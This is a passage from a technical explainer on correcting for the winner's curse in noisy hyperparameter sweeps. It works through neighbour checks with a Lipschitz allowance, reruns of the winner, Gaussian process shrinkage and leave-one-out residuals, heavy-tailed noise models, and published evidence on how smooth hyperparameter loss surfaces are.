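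Any excess over the allowance counts as luck, so z is mainly useful for testing the assumptions. With 30 configurations and six neighbours, luck would push z above 2.9 only about 5% of the time. With these neighbours, the winner would have needed to score about 85.7 to reach 2.9. A score that high would suggest that the expected score changes faster near the winner than L allows, or that the noise is larger than 1.2.

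### How many neighbours

More neighbours improve the two parts of the analysis at different rates.

| Neighbours (m) | Standard error of the winner's excess | Standard error of the neighbours' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 24 | 1.22 | 0.24 |

The first standard error cannot fall below 1.2, because the winner still has only one run. The second keeps falling as neighbours are added, so extra neighbours mainly improve the estimate of the expected score.

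The engineer could also run fewer neighbours several times each. Zhao, Keslin and colleagues (2025), in *Methods of Plausible Inference*, describe this as a trade-off between precise estimates at a few settings and rougher estimates at many. The trade-off hardly matters for the neighbours' average. The average of six neighbours run once each has the same noise as the average of two neighbours run three times each, and using six gives some protection against one neighbour being a poor choice.

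### Could the winner still be the best?

Eckman, Plumlee and Nelson (2020), in *Plausible Screening Using Functional Properties for Simulations with Large Solution Spaces*, use the Lipschitz condition to rule out configurations that cannot be the best. Their application is computer simulation, for instance of a factory schedule, where every run also gives a noisy result. Restated for scores where higher is better, a configuration x can be the optimum only if

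f(x_i) + L·d(x, x_i) ≥ the best expected score among the tested configurations

for every tested configuration x_i. If the neighbours all had expected scores of 81.8, the winner's could be at most 81.9. Any learning rate elsewhere in the sweep with an expected score of 82.5 would then rule it out.

This rule needs exact expected scores. When scores are noisy, Eckman and colleagues consider all functions that obey the Lipschitz limit and have their maximum at x, and rule x out only if all of them fit the measured scores too poorly. The engineer's evidence is much too weak to rule x out this way, because the best expected score in the sweep is unknown and the rates that scored just below the winner have lucky scores too.

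Even with far more runs, a Lipschitz limit may rule out only some of the candidates. Zhao and colleagues simulated a queueing network 100 times at each of 32 settings to find the settings with the best trade-offs between cost and waiting time. By assuming that waiting time was Lipschitz continuous and that cost was convex (bowl-shaped), they ruled out 2,152 of 6,561 possible settings, about a third.

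Some search methods apply the same reasoning during the search. LIPO, from *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), evaluates only points that could still be the maximum, given the scores so far. *A Lipschitz Bandits Approach for Continuous Hyperparameter Optimization* (2023) uses Lipschitz continuity to decide where to sample next.

### Choosing the limit L

Noise makes the steepest slope between any two scores in the sweep an unreliable estimate of L. Calliess (2017), in *Lipschitz Optimisation for Lipschitz Interpolation*, points out that noise makes this estimate unbounded, because two points can be arbitrarily close together and still have different scores. In the sweep, noise alone gives the difference between two scores a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Adjacent rates are 0.10 apart on a log10 scale, so the steepest slope between them would be about 40 points per factor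 of ten even if all the rates were equally good.

A value that large makes the check powerless, as the next table shows for the same winner and neighbours.

| L (points per factor of ten) | Allowance at distance 0.05 | Remaining excess | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With L = 40, the winner could have an expected score of 83.8 with neighbours at 81.8, so the check could not identify a winner as an outlier unless it was more than two points ahead. Too small an L makes a real peak look like luck. At a distance of 0.05, though, any L from 0 to 10 leads to much the same conclusion. Choosing close neighbours makes the result depend less on L.

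Calliess describes a correction that subtracts twice the largest possible noise from each difference between scores before computing the slope. Bell-curve noise has no largest value, so the engineer would have to choose a cutoff. With a cutoff of three standard deviations (3.6 points), the correction would subtract 7.2 points. That is more than the usual gap between the best and worst scores in such a sweep (about 5.9), so every corrected slope would be negative. Calliess prefers to divide the scores into two halves and keep the L that best predicts one half from the other.

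Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, explains that data can put a lower bound on L, the steepest slope anywhere in the range, but not an upper bound, because the function could always be steeper between tested points. Keslin's method finds the smallest L for which some function fits the measured averages acceptably, and this serves as a lower confidence bound. This value can also serve as an estimate, and a lower confidence level makes the estimate larger. However, the proof that the estimate approaches the true value assumes more than three runs of every configuration, so it does not cover a sweep with one run each.

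Limits on how quickly accuracy falls with distance between configurations don't transfer reliably from one task to another. Bateni and colleagues measured this slope for all pairs of configurations in public tuning data, as a fraction of the better configuration's accuracy. They multiplied the 95th percentile of the slopes by a typical distance from their search method. The result allowed a relative drop of 4% for one neural network task and 99%, which is practically no limit, for another with the same settings. Among decision-tree tasks, it ranged from 0.2% to 21%. Their search method uses the 95th percentile as its limit, which they call a practical rule and not a guarantee.

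L also depends on model size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained language models with many random configurations and counted how many came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss. The share rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. An L measured on a small model is therefore likely to be too large for a larger one.

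For the learning rate sweep, a rough idea of the curve is enough to choose L. If the curve is a parabola that peaks in the middle of the range, and its scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, its slope (ignoring sign) is 3.6 points per factor of ten at the ends, 1.8 on average and zero at the peak. An L of 2 then holds for rates within about 0.8 log10 units of the peak. Using 3.6 instead would change z only from 1.62 to 1.56.

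Drawing neighbours from both sides of the winner also helps. If the expected score rises steadily through that region, the neighbours on one side gain about as much as those on the other lose. Only the curvature of the response surface then affects the comparison, and for this parabola it changes the score by less than 0.01 points over a distance of 0.05.

### Choosing the noise level

The e in the formula is the run-to-run noise, which the engineer can measure by running one configuration several times. Google's tuning guide suggests doing this with the best trial and says remeasuring is usually necessary only after a major change to the training pipeline.

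One noise estimate is usually enough for both the winner and its neighbours. Lourie and colleagues (2025) tested this on ResNet18, a small image classifier, by training eight configurations, from good to very bad, 128 times each. For all but the worst, the scores closely followed a bell curve. The standard deviation was larger for the bad configurations but constant at about 0.12 percentage points for the better ones. Noise measured at a bad learning rate is therefore a poor estimate of the noise around a good one.

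The neighbours' scores also provide an estimate of the noise. When L is 2 and the neighbours lie within 0.05 of the winner, their expected scores differ by at most 0.2 points, so the spread of their measured scores is almost entirely noise. The estimate is rough because it uses only six scores, and the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.5 times the measured one.

*Global Optimization of Stochastic Black-Box Functions with Arbitrary Noise Distributions* (Iversen, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no noise estimate. It pools scores from nearby settings, giving closer ones more weight. If a score always lies between 0 and 1 and has average p, its variance cannot exceed p(1 − p), so the method can give a confidence interval without any other knowledge of the noise. But for six equally weighted runs that average 81.8%, the 95% interval would be 42%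 to 97%. The method suits simulations that can be run thousands of times. With only a handful of training runs, measuring the noise is far more informative.

Noise is less certain to follow a bell curve in fine-tuning, where an occasional run may fail badly. If one of the six neighbours scored seven points too low, as one of the three Greek fine-tuning runs did, their average would drop by 1.2 points and the winner would look more like an outlier than it is. The median is safer in such cases.

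### Why the neighbours must be new

The analysis Claesen and De Moor suggested uses the scores of configurations the search has already tried near the winner, so it needs no extra runs. But those scores are weaker evidence than new ones because they helped determine which configuration won.

The winner beat the nearby configurations from the original search by definition, so comparing it with their old scores exaggerates its lead. If seven configurations are equally good and their scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best one will on average score 1.9 points above the mean of the other six. Against six new, equally good neighbours, it would be only 1.6 points ahead. The first gap is larger because removing the luckiest of the seven lowers the average of the rest.

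An adaptive search can also make the neighbours' average too high. It moves towards configurations that scored well, so some of the old neighbours are earlier leaders with lucky scores. The combined bias is hard to calculate because it depends on the search method and on when the search stopped. A fixed grid has much less bias. In the sweep of 30 rates, excluding the winner makes the average of the other scores only about 0.08 points too low if the rates are equally good. The winner's neighbours on the grid are therefore useful for a first check that needs no new runs, although they are further from the winner than new neighbours would be.

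The new neighbours are independent evidence only if the engineer fixes d, m, L and the noise level before running them. Someone who adds neighbours until the average looks right is selecting on luck again. Each neighbour also needs its own seed, because a run with the same starting weights and a slightly different learning rate might share some of the winner's luck.

The engineer should not switch to the top-scoring neighbour either, because the top score among six equally good neighbours is on average about 1.5 points above their true score.

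### Searches with several settings

The number of runs needed for dense sampling around the winner grows quickly with the number of settings. A grid that includes the winner's value, one lower value and one higher value for each setting has 3^p points for p settings, including the winner.

| Settings | Full grid around the winner | Changing one setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
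| 3 | 26 | 6 |
| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

Iversen and colleagues also note that the number of samples their pooling method needs grows exponentially with the number of settings.

The check itself needs far fewer runs. The standard error of the neighbours' average depends on the number of runs, not the number of settings, so the average of six random neighbours is as precise with ten settings as with one. The allowance does have to grow with the number of settings, because neighbours can be further away. If each setting can move by up to 0.05, the furthest possible neighbour is 0.05 away with one setting, 0.11 with five and 0.16 with ten. With L = 2, the allowance is 0.1 points with one setting, 0.2 with five and 0.3 with ten, which is still small. But if the neighbours score badly, the average does not show which setting is responsible.

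Often only a few settings matter. Claesen and De Moor note that searches usually involve five or fewer hyperparameters, although some involve hundreds, and that the important ones are hard to identify in advance. The 2025 paper by Lourie and colleagues gives a way to count them. Near the optimum, the share of random configurations whose expected score is within g points of the best is proportional to g^(γ/2), where γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. Halving g keeps 71% of those configurations if γ is 1 and 13% if γ is 6. In the 2026 study, γ fell towards one as the models grew. Large models therefore need fewer neighbours to cover the settings that matter, though each neighbour takes more compute to train.

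### A winner at the edge of the range

If the winning learning rate is 0.1, the highest in the sweep, all its neighbours have lower rates. They may score lower because the expected score is still rising towards the edge of the range, and there are no neighbours on the other side to offset this trend. Google's guide treats a best point near the boundary as a sign that the search was too narrow and recommends a new study over a wider range. The engineer should therefore extend the sweep beyond 0.1 before checking whether the winner is an outlier.

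Sometimes the range ends where training starts to fail. If training fails at every learning rate above 0.1, for example, the expected score drops by tens of points within a short distance, and no useful value of L allows for a drop that steep. The neighbours on the safe side can still show whether the winner's score was lucky, but including the failed runs in the average would make any winner there look like an outlier. A configuration this close to the failing region may also fail with the next seed. According to Google's guide, best scores that cluster next to a failing region may point to a stability problem, and fixing it may allow higher learning rates.

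Other limits are absolute, such as zero for a dropout rate. A winning configuration at such a limit has neighbours on only one side, so the check has to rely on the full allowance.

### Luck that the neighbours share

The winner and its neighbours answer the same 1,000 questions, so the shared noise s cancels out of the comparison and the check cannot detect it. The uncertainty of ±0.5 covers only the noise between runs. The standard error of 81.8 as an estimate of accuracy on new questions is √(0.5² + 1.2²), or 1.3 points.

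Which questions happen to be on the test can also change which configuration wins. Suppose models trained at higher learning rates do better on history questions, and the test by chance includes too many history questions. The winner and the configurations with similar learning rates then all score higher, and their high scores seem to confirm a lead that would disappear on other questions.

*Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) proves that more runs cannot separate the objective from noise that varies smoothly with the settings. It constructs two different objectives, each with its own smooth noise, so that objective plus noise is identical in both cases. Each setting therefore gives the same score under both objectives, and no method can distinguish them, however many runs it uses.

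The same paper shows that smooth noise has a limited effect on the choice of configuration. Let M be the steepest slope of the noise, and let α describe how sharply the expected score curves away from its peak. The configuration with the highest noisy score then has an expected score at most M²/(2α) below the best. For the parabola in the learning rate example, α is about 2.4. If the chance selection of questions tilted the scores by 0.5 points per factor of ten in learning rate, the chosen configuration's expected score would be at most about 0.05 points below the best. The published score could still be off by a point or more.

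Sharper peaks in the score are more dangerous. *Stable Bayesian optimization* warns that limited validation data can create several spurious ones, and that Bayesian optimisation tends to converge on them. Neighbours inside such a peak would score as well as the winner. A second set of neighbours further out, say at a distance of 0.2, might show how narrow the peak is, but not whether it is real, because a real narrow peak would look the same on these questions. Finding that out requires new test questions.

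### Combining the neighbours with a rerun

Testing nearby configurations shows whether the region around the winner is good, while rerunning the winner with a new seed tests that configuration itself. Before looking at either result, the engineer can set a cut-off of about 83, halfway between the winner's score of 84.0 and the shrunken estimate of 81.9, to separate high scores from low ones.

The average of six neighbours would fall on the wrong side of this cut-off less than 2% of the time, whether their true level was 84.0 or 81.9. A single rerun would do so about 19% of the time, so verdicts that depend on it are less reliable. This unreliability matters most when the neighbours are low and the rerun is high. Suppose only one in 20 winners with low neighbours is a real narrow peak and the rest are outliers. A high rerun would then raise the chance of a real peak from 5% to only about 18%,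 so the engineer would need more reruns before accepting the peak as real.

| Neighbours | Rerun of the winner | Verdict | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Plateau: the whole region is good | Keep the winner; its score needs little correction for run-to-run luck |
| Low | Low | Outlier: the first run was lucky | Use the neighbours' average as the estimate, and reconsider the other high-scoring rates |
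| Low | High | Narrow real peak, or a second lucky run | Rerun the winner several more times; if the peak is real, expect small changes in the setting to lose the gain |
| High | Low | Undecided: an unlucky rerun, or a configuration that sometimes fails | Rerun the winner, or choose a neighbouring rate and test it again |

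## Fitting a smooth surface through noisy scores

Fitting a smooth surface uses every run in the sweep, whereas the neighbour check uses only the winner and a few runs close to it. The engineer assumes that the expected score changes smoothly with the learning rate, fits a curve through the noisy scores, and reads the winner's expected score off the curve. This needs no new runs, although repeating a few runs makes the result much more trustworthy.

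### A parabola around the winner

The simplest version fits a parabola to the winner and the rates near it. Let u count steps along the sweep's grid, so that u = 0 is the winner and u = −1 is the rate just below it. The model is f(u) = a + bu + cu², and a is the fitted score at the winner. With three rates on each side, least squares (minimising the sum of squared gaps between curve and scores) gives

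a = (−2y₋₃ + 3y₋₂ + 6y₋₁ + 7y₀ + 6y₁ + 3y₂ − 2y₃) / 21

Suppose the seven scores are 80.9, 82.3, 81.6, 84.0, 82.0, 81.1 and 81.5. Then a, the parabola's value at the winner, is 82.6. The winner's own score has a weight of one third in a, so a third of its noise remains in the estimate. Refitting the parabola to the other six scores gives 81.9 at the same point.

The fitted curve gives a less precise estimate than a plain average of the six scores. With run-to-run noise of 1.2 points, the refitted value has a standard error of 0.85, compared with 0.49 for the average. The average is too low at a peak, because the rates on both sides are worse, but only by 0.06 points if the true curve is the broad parabola assumed earlier for this sweep. The plain average is therefore better here. A parabola becomes the better choice, despite its extra noise, when the peak is sharper or the window wider, and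 the work of Lourie and colleagues suggests that its shape is often about right near the optimum.

The pooling method of Iversen and colleagues reduces the weights gradually with distance instead of dropping them to zero at the edge of a window. In their simulations, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time when there were many runs, because more runs reduce the noise but not the error from averaging over a curved region.

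A parabola also needs more coefficients as the number of settings grows. It has 3 for one setting, 21 for five and 66 for ten, and the engineer needs at least that many runs near the winner to fit it.

### The Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a prior over whole curves and needs no window or fixed shape. Under this prior, the expected scores of any group of configurations follow a joint normal distribution, with high correlations between nearby configurations. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a textbook chapter, notes that the method is also called kriging, a name from geostatistics.

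A function called the kernel sets the correlations. One common choice, the squared exponential, gives two configurations at distance d a correlation of

ρ(d) = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades. If adjacent rates in the sweep have a correlation of 0.95, ℓ is about 0.32 on the log₁₀ scale. Rates that differ by a factor of two then have a correlation of about 0.65, and rates that differ by a factor of ten are almost uncorrelated.

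Let s be the prior standard deviation of the expected scores and σ the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise. The posterior mean is the average expected score that remains plausible once the measured scores are known. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, write it as

μ(x) = k′(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

The vector y lists the measured scores, each minus the sweep average. K is a table of the prior covariances between the tried configurations, each equal to s² times the correlation, and k lists the covariances between configuration x and each of them. I is the identity matrix, so σ²I adds the noise variance only to the diagonal of K, because each run has its own noise. With a single run, the formula reduces to s²/(s² + σ²) times the score, which is the reliability shrinkage from before.

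### Three scores

Take the winner, at +3.0 relative to the sweep average, and two neighbours at +0.6 and +1.0. Let s be 0.8, σ be 1.2 and every pairwise correlation be 0.95. The matrix C = K + σ²I has 0.64 + 1.44 = 2.08 on its diagonal and 0.95 × 0.64 = 0.608 everywhere else. Solving Cw = y gives w = (1.462, −0.169, 0.103). The winner's estimate is then

0.64 × 1.462 + 0.608 × (−0.169 + 0.103) = 0.90

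| Configuration | Measured | Shrunk on its own | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | +3.0 | +0.92 | +0.90 |
| Neighbour 1 | +0.6 | +0.18 | +0.84 |
| Neighbour 2 | +1.0 | +0.31 | +0.85 |

The winner's estimate is almost the same as it would be without neighbours. The neighbours' estimates rise a lot because the fit now treats the winner's high score as evidence about them too. The winner scored at least 2 points better than either neighbour, but its estimated lead is 0.05 points. It has about a 58% chance of really being better than a given neighbour.

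The winner's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.54 points, compared with 0.67 for a single run. Treating the correlations as equal is a simplification. On a line, two neighbours on opposite sides of the winner would have a correlation of about 0.81, but using that value changes the winner's estimate by only 0.001.

### The leave-one-out residual

The same matrix gives an outlier test. The idea is to remove one run, predict its score from all the others, and see how far off the prediction is. Ginsbourger and Schärer (2021), in *Fast calculation of Gaussian Process multiple-fold cross-validation residuals and their covariances*, describe a shortcut, known since 1983, that avoids refitting the model for every run. For noisy scores, the residual of run i and its variance are

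residual = [C⁻¹y]ᵢ / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

variance = 1 / [C⁻¹]ᵢᵢ

In the three-point case, [C⁻¹y] for the winner is 1.462 and the diagonal entry of C⁻¹ is 0.554, so the residual is 1.462 / 0.554 = 2.64 points. Direct subtraction gives the same result, since the two neighbours alone predict +0.36 and 3.0 − 0.36 = 2.64. The variance is 1.80, so the standard deviation is 1.34 and the winner is 2.0 standard deviations above the value its neighbours predict.

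As in the neighbour check, this figure has to be judged knowing that the run was picked as the best of 30. If the model is right, the largest of 30 independent residuals exceeds 2.0 standard deviations about half the time, so the winner's residual is ordinary. This is a reason to believe the model and its estimate of 81.9.

Ginsbourger and Schärer's formula for the correlations between residuals gives −0.23 for any two runs here. A lucky winner raises the predictions for its neighbours, so normal neighbours look slightly unlucky. Runs at the ends of the range also need care, because the model can predict them from one side only. In one of Ginsbourger and Schärer's examples, the residual at the right-hand end was large although the fitted curve was accurate there.

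The formula extends to leaving out several runs at once. This is useful after dense sampling around the winner, because leaving out one run then tests it mostly against runs with nearly the same configuration. Leaving out the whole cluster tests whether its scores agree with the rest of the surface. When Ginsbourger and Schärer tried both on a problem of locating a contaminant, leaving out clusters gave a better assessment of the model than leaving out single points.

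The shortcut keeps the same s, ℓ and σ throughout, and *Leave-one-out cross-validation and error correction* warns that this introduces a bias. If the engineer estimated σ from scores that include an outlier, σ will be too large and the outlier will look more normal than it is.

### Separating noise from real differences

So far s, ℓ and σ were known. In practice, software usually estimates them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. The information comes from how the gap between two scores grows with the distance between their configurations. Half the average squared gap is

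σ² + s²(1 − ρ(d))

| Distance (log₁₀ units) | Correlation | Half the average squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (a repeat) | 1 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.66 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 2.07 |

Two runs of the same configuration differ only through noise, so the first row of the table gives σ² directly. When two configurations are far apart, the gap between their scores also includes the full real variation. A fit can separate noise from real variation only if the search includes some runs with configurations close enough together to fall near the top of the table.

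Suppose all the configurations are so far apart that their expected scores are unrelated. One explanation of the observed scores is that the noise variance σ² is 2.08 and every configuration is equally good. Another is that σ² is zero and the variance of the expected scores is 2.08. Both make C equal to 2.08 times the identity matrix, so both give the observed scores the same probability, and fitting cannot distinguish between them. The winner's expected score is 81.0 under the first explanation and 84.0 under the second.

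Random searches over many settings often come close to this situation. The sweep of 30 learning rates does better because adjacent rates are 0.10 apart. The gaps between adjacent scores estimate the noise variance to within about a third, provided the expected score changes little between adjacent rates. Running ten configurations twice estimates the variance without that assumption, with a standard error of about 45%, and combining the two estimates is better than using either alone. The repeats should not include the winner, because a lucky first run tends to make the gap between its two scores larger than usual.

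An engineer who already has an estimate of the noise can supply it. *Practical Bayesian Optimization for Model Fitting with Bayesian Adaptive Direct Search* (2017) describes a search program that centres its prior for σ on that estimate, and recommends basing the estimate on the spread of scores near a good solution.

Maximum likelihood is also sensitive to a wrong model. Ginsbourger and Schärer cite experiments in which choosing the kernel's settings to minimise leave-one-out errors was more robust than maximum likelihood when the assumed kernel was wrong, which is common.

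### Freak scores

A bell curve makes scores far from the expected value almost impossible, so a fit that assumes bell-curve noise bends towards an outlier instead of discounting it. For example, if the second neighbour's training run failed and scored −6.0 instead of +1.0, the winner's estimate would drop from +0.90 to −0.37, below the sweep average.

Iversen and colleagues list the usual alternatives when noise does not follow a bell curve. One is a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, and another, for noise with several typical values, is a mixture of distributions. A Student's t looks like a bell curve in the middle but gives extreme values a much higher probability. Its effect on a fit is to reduce the weight of scores far from the curve. With ν degrees of freedom (a lower ν means heavier tails), a score at distance r from the curve counts as if its noise variance were

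σ² × (ν + r²/σ²) / (ν + 1)

With ν = 4 and σ = 1.2, a score 1.2 points from the curve keeps its normal weight. A score 6 points away is assigned 5.8 times the normal noise variance, so it has little effect on the curve.

| Scores of winner and neighbours | Winner's estimate, bell-curve noise | Winner's estimate, Student's t noise |
|---|---|---|
| +3.0, +0.6, +1.0 | +0.90 | +0.75 |
| +3.0, +0.6, −6.0 | −0.37 | about +0.4 |

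The Student's t also gives the winner less weight, so the estimate in the first row falls. That is reasonable if the winner scored high by chance, but it also flattens a real narrow peak. The simple formula for the posterior mean no longer applies with this noise, so software has to approximate the mean, here by finding the most probable curve.

A heavy-tailed fit can overestimate a configuration's expected score when the configuration itself causes occasional failures. If a learning rate fails one run in 20 and loses seven points each time, its expected score is 0.35 points below its typical score. The fit gives the failed runs little weight, so it estimates something closer to the typical score. An engineer who will train the model once and can discard a failed run may prefer that estimate, but someone who retrains automatically every week should count the failures.

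### Three ways to choose

Once there is a surface, the engineer can choose a configuration in three ways:

- The raw-score rule takes the configuration with the highest measured score.
- The tried-point rule takes the configuration with the highest posterior mean among those the search has run.
- The surface-peak rule takes the highest point of the fitted surface, whether or not anyone has run that configuration.

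The raw-score and tried-point rules often disagree. Suppose that, far from the winner, three neighbouring rates each scored 83.0. Under the same assumptions as before, the estimate for each is +1.13, compared with +0.90 for the winner. The tried-point rule picks one of the three, because three good scores close together are better evidence than one very good score with mediocre neighbours. Shrinking every score by the same factor cannot change which rate ranks first.

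*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) recommends the tried-point rule for noisy searches, along with rerunning the candidate winners. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) mentions a more cautious variant that ranks configurations by a quantile of their estimates instead of the mean, and notes that teams running A/B tests often prefer to make the final choice by hand.

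Wang and colleagues tested all three rules inside a search. Their method, expected improvement, picks the next configuration by how much it might beat a reference value, which each rule sets differently. They used six standard test functions with two to six settings and ran 500 evaluations after an initial random sample, with 100 repetitions at each of three noise levels. The rules performed alike with very little noise, but as the noise grew, the raw-score rule became noticeably worse than the other two, especially on the harder functions. In one case with the most noise, the best measured value after the 40 initial runs was already better than the best true value, so the search was trying to beat a value that no configuration could truly reach.

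They also proved that, under their assumptions about the function and the noise, the average regret per run goes to zero as the search continues with either posterior-mean rule. They could not guarantee this for the raw-score rule. In practice they recommend the tried-point rule, because finding the peak of the whole surface requires solving an extra optimisation problem. They note that this agrees with *A benchmark of kriging-based infill criteria for noisy optimization*, an earlier comparison of ten methods.

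These tests measure the average quality of everything the search tried, whereas the engineer needs to know how good the configuration picked at the end is. The noise in the tests was also at most a tenth of the function's standard deviation, while in the learning rate sweep it is one and a half times the real variation. Both the raw-score rule and any estimate of the surface probably do worse in the sweep than in these tests.

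Richter, Friede and Rahnenführer (2021), in *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian Optimization*, compared two ways of finding clinical trial designs with high statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a drug's real effect. They estimated each design's power from 1,000 simulated trials, with a standard error of up to 1.6 points, similar to the noise in the sweep. One method evaluated a grid of 1,350 designs and chose the one with the highest score. The other used Bayesian optimisation with 116 evaluations and the tried-point rule. When they scored the chosen designs again in independent simulations, the two methods did about equally well across 12 scenarios. The Bayesian method was roughly 20 times faster.

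In two scenarios, the second method's choice still had slightly higher power than the grid's own winner after being moved to the nearest grid point, so the grid contained a better design that noise had hidden. In some other scenarios the grid did slightly better, mostly where the best design was near the edge of the range. The comparison changes both the search method and the selection rule, so it doesn't show how much the rule contributed. In the one scenario retested with 5,000 simulated trials per design instead of 1,000, the differences between the methods shrank, as they should if noise was causing the grid's mistakes.

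There is little evidence for model tuning. Schneider and colleagues cite a 2018 study of support vector machines, an older type of classifier, on 118 data sets, in which choosing the configuration by posterior mean could further improve performance on new data.

### When the surface has the wrong shape

The surface-peak rule can pick a configuration that no one has run, so its predicted score depends entirely on the fitted surface. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that such predictions can be badly wrong even without noise.

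In their example, a setting t runs from 0 to 1. The true score rises in a straight line from 0 to a maximum y_max at t₀, then falls in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited exact data, spread evenly over the range, and fits a line through the origin, βt. The least-squares slope is

β = (1 + t₀) y_max / 2

The fitted line keeps rising, so its highest point is at t = 1. It predicts a score of (1 + t₀)y_max/2 there, but the true score is 0. With a maximum of 10 at t₀ = 0.9, the predicted score is 9.5.

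The usual checks on a model do not catch this error. The mean squared error of the line is ε(4 − ε)y_max²/12, where ε = 1 − t₀. With t₀ = 0.99 and a maximum of 10, the root-mean-square error is only 0.6, but the prediction at t = 1 is 9.95 instead of 0. The line is accurate almost everywhere, but its maximum is in the one place where it is wrong. Splitting the data doesn't help, because both halves produce the same line. Unlike the winner's curse in the sweep, which comes from noise, this error does not shrink with more runs.

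Bastani and colleagues concede that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice with one setting, but argue that the problem is more realistic with many. A sudden drop may still occur when only the learning rate varies, since scores can improve steadily up to the point where training breaks down. A curve fitted to the rates that worked would then predict better scores at slightly higher rates, where training may fail.

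The tried-point rule can also fail. With the same straight line, it would pick the tried setting closest to 1, where the predicted score is about 9.5 but the measured score is near 0. The error would show up there as a very large leave-one-out residual. An untried configuration has no residual, so you couldn't detect the error from the existing data.

A Gaussian process is far more flexible than a line, but it usually has one length scale for the whole range. Ginsbourger and Schärer fitted one to a function with a large bump in the middle and a nearly flat stretch to its right. The predicted uncertainty was about the same everywhere, while the real errors were concentrated in the left half. For fixed s, ℓ and σ, that uncertainty depends only on where the runs are, not on their scores, so the winner's standard deviation would still be 0.54 points if it had scored 90.

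Flexible models also rely on regularisation, a built-in preference for simpler or flatter fits, which Bastani and colleagues prove can create false gains too. In their example, refugees go to one of two towns, and their chance of finding a job depends on a personal characteristic but not on the town. Almost everyone went to the same town, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the characteristic matters everywhere or only in that town. A regularised regression splits the effect evenly between the two explanations, and so wrongly predicts that sending some people to the other town would improve their chances. Similarly, if nearly every run in a search used the same batch size, the fitted model could predict false gains for the few other batch sizes.

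They also simulated a realistic version with 43 locations, in which no assignment could raise employment, but evaluations based on a fitted model still showed gains of around 60%. The practice is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported the benefit of a decision chosen from data, 53 calculated it from a fitted model.

How much this matters for tuning depends on how far the surface's peak is from the nearest run. In the sweep, every point between the lowest and highest rates is within 0.05 log₁₀ units of a tried one, so the surface-peak rule can gain or lose little. In a search over ten settings, the peak may be far from any run, and its predicted score is then only a reason to run that configuration next.

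## Whether scores really change smoothly

The neighbour check and the fitted surface both assume that learning rates close together have similar expected scores. If expected scores had narrow spikes instead, a winner could score far above its neighbours and still have an expected score of 84%. Thirty noisy runs are too few to rule that out, so the evidence has to come from experiments in which researchers trained hundreds or thousands of models.

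### A smooth peak with bell-curve noise

In their 2025 paper, Lourie and colleagues claim that the expected score near the best settings is a quadratic function of those settings, however complicated the surface is elsewhere. The function is a parabola for one setting and a smooth dome for several. They also claim that each run adds bell-curve noise of constant size to the expected score.

At the top of any smooth peak the slope is zero, so close to the top only the curvature matters. With one setting, the expected score at distance x from the peak is about β − cx², where β is the best expected score and c measures the curvature. A configuration is within g points of the best if x is at most √(g/c), so the width of that range is proportional to √g. If γ settings matter, the range becomes an ellipsoid with a volume proportional to g^(γ/2). A random search that draws configurations evenly will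 therefore find that

share of configurations with an expected score above y = ((β − y)/(β − α))^(γ/2)

Here α is the score at which the formula reaches 100%. Adding noise with standard deviation σ gives a distribution with four unknowns, which Lourie and colleagues call the noisy quadratic.

The formula lets them test the theory without knowing where the peak is. They run a random search, sort the scores and fit the noisy quadratic to the scores that beat a threshold. Judging by eye, they then find the loosest threshold at which the fitted curve still matches the observed one. The share of configurations that beat that threshold measures how much of the search space has the simple form. They trained 1,024 random configurations in each of three settings.

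| Model | Task | Hyperparameters varied | Share where the form holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 33M | Learning to predict web text | 6 | 44% |
| DeBERTaV3 | Fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 5 | 57% |
| ResNet18 | Classifying images | 8 | 34% |

These searches were wide. The learning rates for the Llama model spanned four orders of magnitude, one more than the engineer's sweep. Among the other architectures, the lowest share was 18%, for AlexNet, an older image model. The percentages are shares of random draws, so a wider search space would lower them even if the surface stayed the same.

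The assumption about noise has more direct support. Lourie and colleagues retrained ResNet18 configurations 128 times each and found that the standard deviation of the error rate had already settled at about 0.0012, even well outside the region where the quadratic form holds.

Neither test shows that neighbouring configurations score alike, because a distribution of scores doesn't record which configuration produced which score. Randomly shuffling the 1,024 scores among the configurations would leave the distribution and the fit unchanged but make the surface jagged. The good fit is still some evidence, since the theory predicted the shape of the distribution, but direct evidence of smoothness has to come from comparing neighbouring configurations.

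### Maps of whole search spaces

Huang and Li (2023) collected that evidence in *On the Hyperparameter Loss Landscapes of Machine Learning Models*. They scored more than 11 million configurations on regular grids, across six kinds of model and 63 data sets, and produced about 1,500 maps. Two configurations counted as neighbours if they differed by one grid step in one setting.

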